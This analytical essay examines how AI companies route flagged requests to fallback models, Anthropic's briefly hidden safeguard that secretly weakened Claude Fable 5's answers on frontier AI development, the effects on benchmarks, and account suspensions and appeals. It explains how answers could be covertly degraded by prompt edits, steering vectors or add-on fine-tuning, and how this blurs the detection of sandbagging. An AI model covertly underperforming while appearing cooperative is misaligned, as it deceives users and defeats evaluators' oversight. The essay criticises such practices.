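Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but they show a notice and label the reply. The replacement model depends on the subject of the request. As of October 2026, flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 went to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

Users can go back to Fable at any time, but the flagged message stays in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing it first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to rewrite the message or send it to the weaker model.

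API customers who turn on fallback can let Anthropic choose the replacement model or name up to three models to try in order. A marker at the handover records which model declined, which one took over, and the category of the refusal. If the classifier interrupts an answer being sent word by word, the second model continues from the text already written, and only the marker shows where the first model stopped.

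These arrangements were still in place in November 2026, when Anthropic's developer documentation described the refusal format for Fable 5.1 and the newer Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Haiku customers, however, have to set up the retry in their own software. The safeguard on AI development, which was once hidden, now uses the same visible fallback.

A notice that a request has moved to a different model works best when someone is looking at the screen. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how professional testers struggled to tell which model they were measuring. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs and sort the results themselves.

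The effect on their results could be large. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when Vals counted refusals as failures. Opus therefore contributed about 38 points, or roughly 40% of the correct answers, which anyone who saw only the first score would have credited to Fable. However, these tests predate Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier, and GPQA has unusually many questions on the subjects that Fable's classifiers screen for.

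The table answers the four visibility questions for each design.

| Design | Is the user told? | Which rule? | What conduct? | How can the user contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | Only on asking | No | No | Complaint to support; no opt-out |
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | At first, only through the logs | No | No | Identity verification, if the user knew to apply |
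| Codex rerouting, April 2026 | Yes, by a notice | Subject only | No | Feedback command or verification |
| OpenAI's additional checks, mid-2026 | Yes, by a message | Subject in the older wording, not in the newer | No | Thumbs-down button or support |
| Claude apps, late 2026 | Yes, by a notice and a label | The notice explains the switch; Anthropic's help page lists the possible subjects | No | Feedback form; verification in some fields |
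| Claude API, late 2026 | Yes, if the software reads the response | A category, sometimes empty | No | Support or verification in some fields |

Under all of these designs, the user doesn't learn what conduct triggered the action, so Anthropic can advise her to edit her message without saying which part.

### The case for routing over refusal

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience than an outright refusal from Fable". The argument is strongest when most flagged requests are harmless, which can easily happen. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless requests. It would flag 1,998 harmless requests, or about 95% of everything it flags. Refusing every flagged request would leave those 1,998 unanswered in order to stop 99 harmful ones.

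Within weeks, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. With a fallback model, a programmer whose harmless request is flagged can at least keep working.

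Routing also sends the 99 harmful requests to the second model, so it makes sense only if that model can't do serious damage or will refuse. This is plausible for hacking and biology, where the worry is what the newest model can do that older ones can't. Routing makes less sense for distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs to train another. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 rather than sending them to another model.

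However, a fallback also lets the company tolerate more mistakes, because each one disrupts the user less. Frequent outright refusals would probably have put more pressure on Anthropic to narrow Fable's wide safety margin quickly. If users can't see the switches, the company faces almost no pressure to do so.

### Paying for one model and getting another

The subscriber's complaint is that the company advertised a choice of models, she chose one and paid, and a different one answered. Her flat monthly fee stays the same when this happens. The company can reply that its terms allow it to enforce safety rules, and few people would say that a subscription entitles someone to help with a cyberattack. That reply is weaker when the request was harmless, and it doesn't explain why the menu should still show the model she chose when another one is answering.

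Emotional conversations with ChatGPT are the hardest case. The people OpenAI was trying to protect might be the most likely to use an opt-out. A notice that the system had detected distress could also feel intrusive or insulting. But a small label with the model's name would reveal nothing about the user's state of mind and would have answered most of the complaint about secrecy.

API customers pay by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the rate of the model that wrote it. It also charges for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, including those for biology but not those for cybersecurity. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biologist who submitted 100,000 tokens of research papers and got a refusal would owe $1 for the refusal, plus the charge for the answer from Opus.

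Anthropic says it charges for refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks, and only in categories where false positives are rarest. But it also says that Fable falls back to another model on a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, and it doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. A virologist whose legitimate question is refused still pays for the refusal, yet she may not count as a false positive, because the classifier did what Anthropic intended.

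### Verification as an exemption

Both companies let some customers avoid routing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 as a pilot in which individuals could verify their identity and businesses could request access for whole teams. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A small group of partners can also use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas.

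The exemptions are narrower than they may sound. The Codex user who found GPT-5.2 in his logs later wrote that the rerouting had returned even though he had verified himself. By November 2026, OpenAI was tying each approval on its first cyber tier, Daybreak Blue, to a particular person or service, project, model and product, so approval for one model, for example, doesn't carry over to another. According to its help page, a business can't extend its approval to its customers. Anthropic's cyber programme did not yet include Opus 5.5, so a verified penetration tester who wanted fewer restrictions had to use an older model.

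Verification is a reasonable answer to the model's inability to identify who is asking. But it requires honest users to hand over more information to get what other subscribers receive without it, and an independent tester may find it harder to prove her credentials than a large security firm would. Anthropic is also starting to consider "account trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5, which could let some users skip verification. However, two people could then send the same request and get different models, for reasons neither can see.

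## Weakening answers in secret: the Claude Fable 5 case

Routing leaves a trace, if only in a log file, because a different model writes the answer. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that left no trace a user could find. When someone seemed to want help building advanced AI models, Fable 5 still answered under its own name, but with hidden degradation, meaning that Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic gave this up within about two days and apologised.

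### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. Understanding AI found the safeguard announced on page 13, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the passage before Anthropic replaced it. The passage described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the software that runs a new model's first and longest stage of training), the infrastructure for spreading that training over many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips.

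Fable 5 would not hand such requests to another model, though it did so with requests about cybersecurity and biology. A programmer who checked the logs for the model's name, as the Codex subscriber had in February, would therefore have found Fable 5 listed.

Anyone who reached page 13 therefore knew that Anthropic would weaken some answers, but nobody could find out which. The disclosure was also easy to miss. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic told users that Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics and promised, in a line Interconnects quoted, that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". The promise covered only the visible safeguards, but someone who read only the announcement could easily have assumed that every restriction came with a notice. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly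 reported that the model's documentation did not mention the restriction at all.

Still, the public probably learned of the safeguard only because page 13 described it. Goldman traced the outcry to that paragraph, not to a bad answer that somebody had caught. Engadget reported that researchers had noticed the behaviour, but it described a quiet switch to a lesser model, which this safeguard did not involve. Anthropic was blamed for a safeguard that another company could have used without disclosing it, and a competitor might conclude that Anthropic's mistake was the disclosure.

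### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples, without specifying which of them Fable 5 used.

Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. The service might rewrite a question to make it less specific, or add an instruction to stick to textbook generalities. The user sees only her own words and the reply. This is the simplest method to build, but the model might ignore the added text or mention it in the answer.

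Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and updates them in a series of layers. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait such as thoroughness. One way is to run the model on thorough and careless examples, average the numbers for each group, and subtract the thorough average from the careless one. If *h* is the list of numbers at one layer and *v* is the difference between the averages, the service then replaces *h* while the model is writing:

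*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the push towards carelessness. A small value might make the answer slightly less thorough, and a very large one can turn it into nonsense. The push adds no text that the model could quote.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) changes a model's behavior through further training. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training, while PEFT usually leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on. In a common version, the service uses *W* + *BA* in place of a table of weights *W*, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. A company could train an add-on that makes the model give mediocre help with training infrastructure,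 then load it only for requests that its detection system had flagged.

All three methods need some way of deciding which requests to weaken, so they still produce false positives but hide them from the user.

The damage can also be hard to control. Anthropic disclosed in the revised system card that early prototypes had caused "repeated reasoning failures" in the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. The company, which tracks possible signs of distress in its models, had seen some in these cases but found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched. That finding concerns the model's welfare and does not establish the quality of the weakened answers.

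The passage on page 13 left open whether a weakened answer would be shorter, vaguer or wrong. A vague answer may send an engineer to another source, but a plausible wrong one can harm her far more than a refusal. A refusal from Fable would lose her a minute, but if she accepts training code with a subtle flaw and runs it for two days on 64 chips rented at $3 an hour each, she will have spent $9,216 before she finds the problem.

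With hidden degradation, the company judges one person's request and holds back a better answer that the model could have given. The company knows it has done this, so it could tell the user. A defender of the safeguard could reply that companies shape every model in training, often making it worse at something, and nobody expects a label on each answer that suffers. But those effects are part of the product that every customer gets.

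### How many people it could have affected

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". If traffic means requests, that is about 300 in every million, most of them from fewer than one in every 1,000 organisations.

For those organisations, the effect could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, 0.1% of organisations would send 0.1% of all requests. Affected requests made up 0.03% of the total, so if they all came from these organisations:

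0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

Because Anthropic's figure was "fewer than" 0.1%, an organisation with average traffic would have at least 30% of its requests weakened. Organisations that build AI models probably use Claude more than most, though, and the minimum falls proportionally as traffic rises. It would be 3% for a laboratory with ten times the average traffic, and 0.3%, or about one request in 330, for one with a hundred times the average.

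Anthropic's two figures are therefore consistent with a safeguard that spoiled nearly a third of a small group's work, but also with one that a large laboratory would barely have noticed. They also don't separate correct flags from mistakes. Most customers had a tiny chance of getting a weakened answer. But anyone doing machine-learning work who received a poor answer could now suspect the safeguard and had no way to rule it out, and far more people were in that position than were affected by the safeguard.

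### Why Anthropic wanted the limit

In the system card, Anthropic traced its fear of helping less careful developers to a February risk report, and said it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It also wanted more protection than the ban in its terms, which does little to stop people willing to break it. Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was especially worried about Chinese rivals.

In the same system card, Anthropic gave a more modest assessment of what the model could do for AI research, concluding that it "remains well below the capability level of our human engineers". Anthropic also had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. A tool that can't replace an engineer can still speed one up, so these findings don't refute the case for a limit. But they make it harder to see why Anthropic hid this safeguard and not the one for biology, where it considered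 the model able to give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

### Objections to the secrecy and to the limit

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, made the most detailed objection. He argued that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI". A misaligned system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Strictly speaking, the charge doesn't fit, because Fable 5 was doing what Anthropic designed it to do. But the result is much the same for the user, who has asked for help from a system that is working against her request while appearing to cooperate.

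Anthropic faced a similar overlap in its own risk assessment. The system card lists the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. According to the changelog, the original version of that section had a footnote about the alignment of models with the hidden safeguard. Anthropic deleted the footnote once the safeguard became visible.

Lambert accepted Anthropic's visible filters but asked why it had not also built a classifier to downgrade AI research requests. The company did roughly that a day later. Dean Ball also objected mainly to the concealment. In a post that Engadget quoted, he called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade machine-learning research without telling the user.

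Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard expected it to increase the imbalance of power between Anthropic and everyone else. Willison thought the justification still felt "pretty science-fiction", and after the reversal he wrote that dropping the whole category of refusals would have been better. These objections apply equally to a visible safeguard. They also concern competition between AI companies, which is a separate issue from whether customers should know what they have received.

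Goldman also quoted Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist. Neyshabur imagined Claude telling an Alzheimer's researcher, "I'm becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part of it." The example goes beyond the scope Anthropic had described, since few medical researchers build frontier language models. But a medical researcher who uses machine learning could not have confirmed that she was outside that scope. With a visible safeguard, she could have found out by trying.

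Reactions to Fable 5 varied. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, focused on the model's performance and did not dwell on the restrictions. Performance probably mattered more to most users too, since they had no reason to ask for help with a pretraining pipeline.

The secrecy is harder to defend than the limit, because a company can refuse a service without misleading anyone.

### The damage to research

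An evaluation measures how well a model performs, and a tester usually treats the result as evidence of what the model can do. Hidden degradation breaks that link. Suppose a tester gives Fable 5 a set of tasks on training infrastructure and it solves 65% of them. That could be its true ability. It could also be a model that solves 80% at full strength and 50% when weakened, with the safeguard acting on half the tasks. If *s* is the share of tasks affected, the second model's score in percent is:

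score = 80 − 30*s*

The tester knows only the score, not *s*, the 80 or the 30, so she can't tell whether the model is weak or has been weakened. Running the test again would measure the 65% more precisely but wouldn't explain it.

When the company records its interventions, a tester can at least separate out the affected results. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long autonomous tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards had sent work to Opus 4.8. The flagged tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the harm from switching, but the testers knew which tasks to exclude.

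Anthropic could also compare the restricted model with the unrestricted one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic measured 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus in 20.9% of attempts. Independent testers had no public access to Mythos 5 for such a comparison, and the hidden safeguard would also have left them without a record of its interventions.

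Secret weakening also made it harder for safety researchers to identify sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Anthropic examined that possibility in the same system card. If an outside researcher had found Fable 5 doing surprisingly badly at AI development, the model might have been bad at it, it might have been sandbagging, or Anthropic might have been holding it back. The last two would look very similar from outside but call for different responses.

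The safeguard also covered the subject of an important claim by Anthropic, that Fable 5 was far behind human engineers at AI research. Anyone using the model to check this claim might have received answers the company had weakened. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had examined the model before release and reached a conclusion consistent with Anthropic's. Researchers without that kind of access could not have repeated the check with any confidence.

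Scientists who use the model as a tool could also be misled. A doctoral student might ask Fable 5 to write code for her new method of training models across many machines. If the safeguard made the code a little inefficient, her method could look slower than the existing one, and she might abandon it. Her conclusion about the method would be wrong, and nothing in her records would connect the error to the safeguard. Understanding AI reported that critics worried about both academic testing and public-interest AI research.

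A dispute in July illustrates the difference visibility makes. When Fable 5 returned after a suspension, many users were convinced that it had become less capable. The blogger paddo (2026) recalled in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside testing group found the cause in a day. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5's own weights had not changed. If Anthropic had used steering vectors instead, the testers might have confirmed that the scores had dropped, but every answer would have carried the same model name.

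### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the launch. Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible, with the same fallback to Opus 4.8 as for cybersecurity and biology. The company told developers, in a message that Willison reproduced, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

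Anthropic kept the restriction itself but revised the system card on 11 June, recording the change in a list at the front. The new passage describes classifiers that "narrowly target frontier LLM development" and should not affect most AI research. It omits the original's three methods, the estimates of 0.03% and 0.1%, and the admission that users would not see the safeguard at work. The change list mentions an "initial version" without explaining that this version was hidden, and a later section refers only to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Readers who want the original wording have to find it quoted by someone else.

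Outsiders had at most three days to detect the hidden safeguard. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a different problem, the Amazon researchers' method of getting around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. The short window may help explain the lack of confirmed examples, and it means nobody knows how long the concealment would have lasted.

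Lambert credited Anthropic with acting quickly, but added in an update that the change "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". The visible safeguard also had a practical drawback: more false positives, which Anthropic had told users to expect.

### False positives and later models

By September, Anthropic was listing frontier LLM development, along with biology and distillation, as one of the three subjects with its lowest false-positive rates. Its developer documentation refers to "low volumes of false positives", but neither page gives a number. The hidden version has no published figure either, only a promise of "very few", so outsiders can't tell whether making the safeguard visible caused the increase Anthropic had predicted.

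A low number of mistakes is also limited reassurance, because a large share of the flags could still be wrong. Suppose the classifier still flags 300 requests in a million and half of those flags are wrong. Only 150 requests in a million would be false positives, but a machine-learning engineer could expect half the notices she received to be mistakes. Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier. The company also charges for these refusals, as it does for refusals in biology.

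Anthropic's visible safeguards in other subjects have improved, though not steadily. In July, the cybersecurity classifier became more likely to flag harmless programming after the company closed the gap that Amazon had found. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5.1, released in September, produced fewer false alarms in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic attributed this to Fable 5.1's greater hacking ability. A safeguard on AI development could follow a similar course, becoming more precise but losing some of that precision whenever a stronger model arrives.

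Anthropic also published how much some of these restrictions reduced performance. paddo reported that Anthropic had put Fable 5.1 and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 in the same results table for the first time. A footnote attributed a 5.1-percentage-point gap on Terminal-Bench to the cybersecurity safeguards. The public had no such comparison for the hidden safeguard in June.

Anthropic kept the limit on AI development in Fable 5.1, describing it as covering "a narrow set" of tasks, including distributed training, chip design and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips. Pretraining pipelines, the first example in June, are missing from this list, but both lists contain only examples, so the company may still restrict them. Its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also includes frontier LLM development in its billing rules, which suggests that the restriction has spread beyond the Fable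 models.

Developers whose requests are blocked now receive the category "frontier_llm". Anthropic defines this as help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Developers can now at least identify the rule, although the explanation is more openly commercial than the one Anthropic gave in June.

It is less clear whether the limit on AI development continued in Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which neither confirms nor rules out that the limit continued.

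## Account suspensions, notices and appeals

A suspended user finds out as soon as she tries to log in, unlike the users whose answers Anthropic secretly weakened in June 2026, who had no way of knowing. But she may never learn the reason for the suspension, and she often loses the saved conversations that could help her dispute it.

### From a flag to a closed account

A suspension begins with a signal that something may be wrong, and some of these signals come from content. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists detection methods that include classifiers, blocklists, reports from other people, and digital fingerprints of known material.

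Other signals, such as sign-up from an unsupported country, have little to do with what the user typed. OpenAI may restrict an account if an outsider seems to have gained access to it, or if the owner hasn't completed a required identity or age check. It also looks for links between accounts. When it bans someone over violence, it may ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In early November 2026, it began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026).

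The developer who tested her server could therefore lose her account for a reason unrelated to the test, such as logging in from an unsupported country. If she assumes the test was the reason, her appeal will address the wrong issue.

It is not always clear whether a person or an automated system decides to ban an account. In its post about violence, OpenAI describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts, read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. If they find an offence that calls for a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately. In its general policy, OpenAI says only that staff "may review flagged content". According to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated detection typically leads to a warning or a blocked answer, and to a ban only in "a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI does not promise in any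 of these documents that a person approves every ban.

The notice usually comes by email. OpenAI tells users to look there for the reason, including in their spam folder, but in its policy it says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons". Someone who gets no email sees the login message "You do not have an account because it has been deleted or deactivated". According to OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted*, the same message appears whether the user deleted the account or OpenAI closed it.

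Users who lose an account usually lose its contents too. Anthropic lets banned users export their data from the screen that links to the appeal form, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI's help page on closures doesn't mention exports. Access to the data matters for the appeal as well as for the user's work, because the conversations are often the best evidence of what the user did.

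OpenAI users appeal through a link in the email notice. Those who can't open the email can use a web form, and those who never received it have to contact support. OpenAI asks for account identifiers, an explanation of why the decision was wrong, and the dates of any suspected break-in. Anthropic warns that its replies to appeals are taking longer than normal.

Replies to appeals can be very short. In an unverified post in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* (2026), a subscriber quoted OpenAI as upholding its decision and adding, "We will no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case." Other users have posted the same sentence. It does not identify the conduct at issue or address the user's arguments.

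### What the companies put in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish help pages for suspended users. The table compares what they offer.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | Breaches of its policies or terms; suspected break-ins; unfinished identity or age checks | Repeated policy violations; sign-up from an unsupported location; breaches of its terms |
| Warning | For some violations, with a chance to correct them | Sent for suspected policy violations, but not promised before every ban |
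| Human review | Staff assess accounts flagged over violence and "may" review other flagged content | The Safeguards team can investigate on appeal |
| Data after a ban | No export offered on the closure page; support has referred a banned user to a privacy portal | Self-service export, sometimes restricted |
| Refunds | Support handles questions during a temporary suspension | Not mentioned on the page about bans |

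In June 2026, OpenAI told users on its page that its team would review their requests and respond "as promptly as possible". By mid-November, OpenAI had removed that sentence and warned that a review did not guarantee an account's return. The newer page is clearer in other ways. It distinguishes between warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and OpenAI also says there that discussing a sensitive topic will not by itself lead to a permanent closure.

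*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) showed that Google and Microsoft make a similar basic offer in their contracts. The study examined the terms of six consumer services as of 6 November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. Two people read each set of terms using a list of 59 questions, and an adjudicator helped them resolve their differences.

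All six companies reserved the right to suspend a user or end the contract over a violation, and all explained what would then happen to subscription fees. None specified which violations would lead to suspension and which to termination, so a user can't tell from the contract whether she could lose her account over a first mistake.

Seven months before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its hidden safeguard, the company's terms included a third penalty, degrading the service. Anthropic didn't explain in the terms what this meant or whether it would tell customers when it applied the penalty. Pandit and colleagues don't connect the clause to any particular safeguard.

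Four of the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offered some option of human intervention in suspension or termination decisions, while the terms of Mistral and DeepSeek didn't address it. (One summary table in the paper has crosses for all four, but the text and the full results agree that they offered it.) This is a modest commitment, since it could mean that a person studies the whole case or just glances at a score and confirms it.

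The terms also made users solely responsible for what they type and what the model writes. In principle, a user could lose her account over an answer she didn't want. Pandit and colleagues objected that users can't see how the filters work and have little control over the model, so they can't reliably avoid a violation.

The study covers contracts, not help pages, which can contain promises that the contracts leave out. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI have since changed some of their documents, although a preliminary check by Pandit and colleagues suggested that several of the main problems remained.

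### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI suspended an unknown number of accounts by mistake. Its status page attributed the mistake to "an issue". The timeline copied in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) shows that OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm and had restored access by 4:09 pm. The company emailed the people affected and worked on repairing their subscriptions and credits.

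Later that month, OpenAI made a different mistake. The company took about ten hours to fix it after identifying it, according to OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026).

OpenAI responded well by restoring the suspended accounts in under three hours. It treated the problem as a technical fault, which suggests that most users didn't have to win an appeal. However, it didn't publish the cause or the number of accounts affected, which made the complaints that followed hard to judge.

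In *Account Deactivated*, a user called rvarella reported receiving a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support account confirmed on the forum that a known issue had led to incorrect deactivations, and suggested appealing again. The user replied that the system wouldn't allow another appeal. Support then said that the relevant team had reviewed the account, that the outcome was unchanged, and that it could not provide "any additional information regarding the enforcement decision". It recommended the privacy portal for the user's data.

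OpenAI may have banned this user for a real violation that happened to fall on the same day, or it may have missed the account when it restored the others. The public exchange is consistent with both explanations. The user's description is unverified, and someone who had broken the rules might well leave that out. OpenAI has good reason not to discuss a customer's conversations on a public forum, but according to the user, it didn't explain the decision privately either. Outsiders therefore can't check the user's claim of innocence or the company's claim to have reviewed the case properly.

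Even totals for closed and restored accounts would have helped. Suppose OpenAI rightly closes 1,000 accounts and a fault wrongly closes another 10,000. If the company restores 99% of the wrongly closed accounts, 100 innocent users are still locked out. If everyone still locked out complains, about one in 11 of them is innocent. If the company restores only 90%, 1,000 innocent users remain locked out and the share rises to one in two. These figures are invented, but OpenAI has the real ones and could publish them without revealing anything about a particular customer.

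Other users describe winning an appeal but remaining locked out. The subscriber in *Account Deactivated* lost access on 9 July, and OpenAI first said this was an error. Two days later, it upheld a "warning" in a second message, although the account was still closed. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a self-described doctoral student researching the security of language models quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly issued a warning". The student still couldn't access the account or its prepaid credits.

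Both reports are unverified, and both conflict with OpenAI's stated policy of reversing an enforcement action after a successful appeal. This may be because OpenAI treats the warning and the closure as separate decisions. On its help page, OpenAI tells people who have received separate notices about a suspension and another action to use the link for the decision they want reviewed. A user could then successfully appeal the warning and still have a closed account. The student instead suspected that an automated "final decision" was blocking all further messages.

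### The complaints of November 2026

On 7 and 8 November, many more ChatGPT users reported losing their accounts, including some on the $200-a-month Pro plan. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described these reports as unverified. Most of the users it covered received no email before losing access, and one had used the same Pro account for five years.

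*ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Pro subscriber whose account was closed. The subscriber belonged to OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme, protected the account with a physical security key, and suspected that connecting through VPN servers in several regions had caused the closure. Another subscriber was told of a suspected link to an account that OpenAI had already closed. This subscriber denied having any other account and appealed, but the appeal was rejected about an hour later.

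A reviewer could read a short file in an hour, but an automatic reply could also take that long, so the user can't tell which it was. It is also unclear how anyone could prove that they don't own another account unless OpenAI identifies the account or at least explains whether the link was a card, a device or an address.

OpenAI's support account told the first of these users on the developer forum that it couldn't handle individual appeals in public, and directed people to the usual links. When 凤凰网 published its report on 8 November, OpenAI had not given a general explanation or said how many accounts were affected. The site also cautioned that the closures had not been shown to be part of a single operation.

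Without an explanation, users came up with their own theories, which 机器之心 collected. Many of the closed accounts had reportedly belonged to people who shared subscriptions, resold API credits or turned Codex access into an unofficial API. OpenAI had recently acted against distillation, and new usage policies were due to take effect on 20 November. Some people joked that a manager recently hired from Anthropic had brought that company's banning habits with her.

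A campaign against resellers is plausible, but outsiders would find it hard to tell apart from a detector that made many mistakes. Resellers who lost their accounts would have little reason to admit to reselling, and some people who reported losing theirs said they had only used them normally. OpenAI could have announced that it was closing resold accounts without describing how it found them, and ordinary users would then at least have known what they had to disprove.

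### A whole company, and Google's coding tools

Suspensions become harder to understand when they affect a group. In April 2026, an employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, reported in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that about 70 colleagues had lost access to Claude at once. The report is unverified. Each person received an email with a link to an individual appeal form, so the employee first searched their own recent activity for a cause. Colleagues realised that the ban covered everyone only when they compared notes on Slack.

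The administrators had received no warning either. A day and a half after submitting the form, the company had heard nothing. Its API account, which was billed separately, still worked, and the company received a renewal bill for it, but the administrators couldn't log in to inspect the charges. Staff wondered whether the ban had been triggered by conversations about fertiliser, which can be an ingredient in explosives, or about GPS satellites. They couldn't confirm this and didn't know what to avoid in future.

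Anthropic's help page now says that if the company pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, members in good standing see which organisation is on hold and can click a button to request a review. This would have cleared up part of the confusion by showing members that the hold applies to the organisation rather than to them individually, though "unusual activity" still doesn't identify the cause.

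In February 2026, users of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, began finding that Google had disabled their access. The notice cited a "violation of Terms of Service" but no particular clause. Vadim (2026), in *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, wrote that he had connected an outside tool called OpenClaw, had since stopped using it, and had received no reply to his 11 February appeal. Others in the thread had waited up to ten days. One thought the cause might be an extension that tracked his quota use.

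These are users' own reports, but Google confirmed the central point. A Google employee linked the bans to third-party tools and announced "a system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts". This was probably the quickest remedy for most people, since nobody had to read hundreds of emails first. But an automatic reversal can be wrong about an account, just as an automatic ban can. One user, who had appealed several times since early March, was still suspended on 20 April and asked whether the review was pending, the system had missed the account, or Google had made the ban permanent.

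In the Antigravity thread, several users who had to guess why they were suspended confessed to using an outside tool, promised to stop, and described how they had revoked its access. Their guesses were sensible, and Google's later message supports them. But if Google had suspended one of them for another reason, such as signs of a stolen password, that user would have admitted to an unrelated violation without fixing the actual problem.

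### Appealing against a category

OpenAI often gives suspended users a category of violation, such as "Cyber Abuse". This is more information than Google's notice gave, but users may still not know what specific conduct they need to explain or dispute.

If OpenAI closes the developer's account under that heading, she could have several defences, each needing different evidence. She might have a signed contract permitting the test, a document showing that the suspicious text came from something she had asked ChatGPT to summarise, or access logs showing that an intruder had stolen her API key. She might also admit to everything and use the wording of the policy to argue that it doesn't forbid what she did. If she doesn't know which request caused the ban, she has to pick one defence or submit them all. Submitting them all could hurt her, because claiming that she had permission would undermine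 a claim that someone else did it.

An unverified post by tanwe, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, describes a cybersecurity recruiter whose account was deactivated after they pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT. The recruiter believed that phrases in the résumés such as "penetration testing" and "exploit development" had triggered a classifier. After a form rejection, the recruiter offered to provide job postings, hiring records and the prompts themselves. This would be strong evidence if the résumés were the cause, but it would not help if OpenAI had acted on a different conversation. A reviewer could then reject the appeal without the recruiter ever learning why.

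In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026), a development team made the argument closest to our developer's. The team reported that OpenAI had closed their Pro account on 21 June after they scanned their own app for vulnerabilities. Proof of ownership might settle that case if the scans were what OpenAI objected to.

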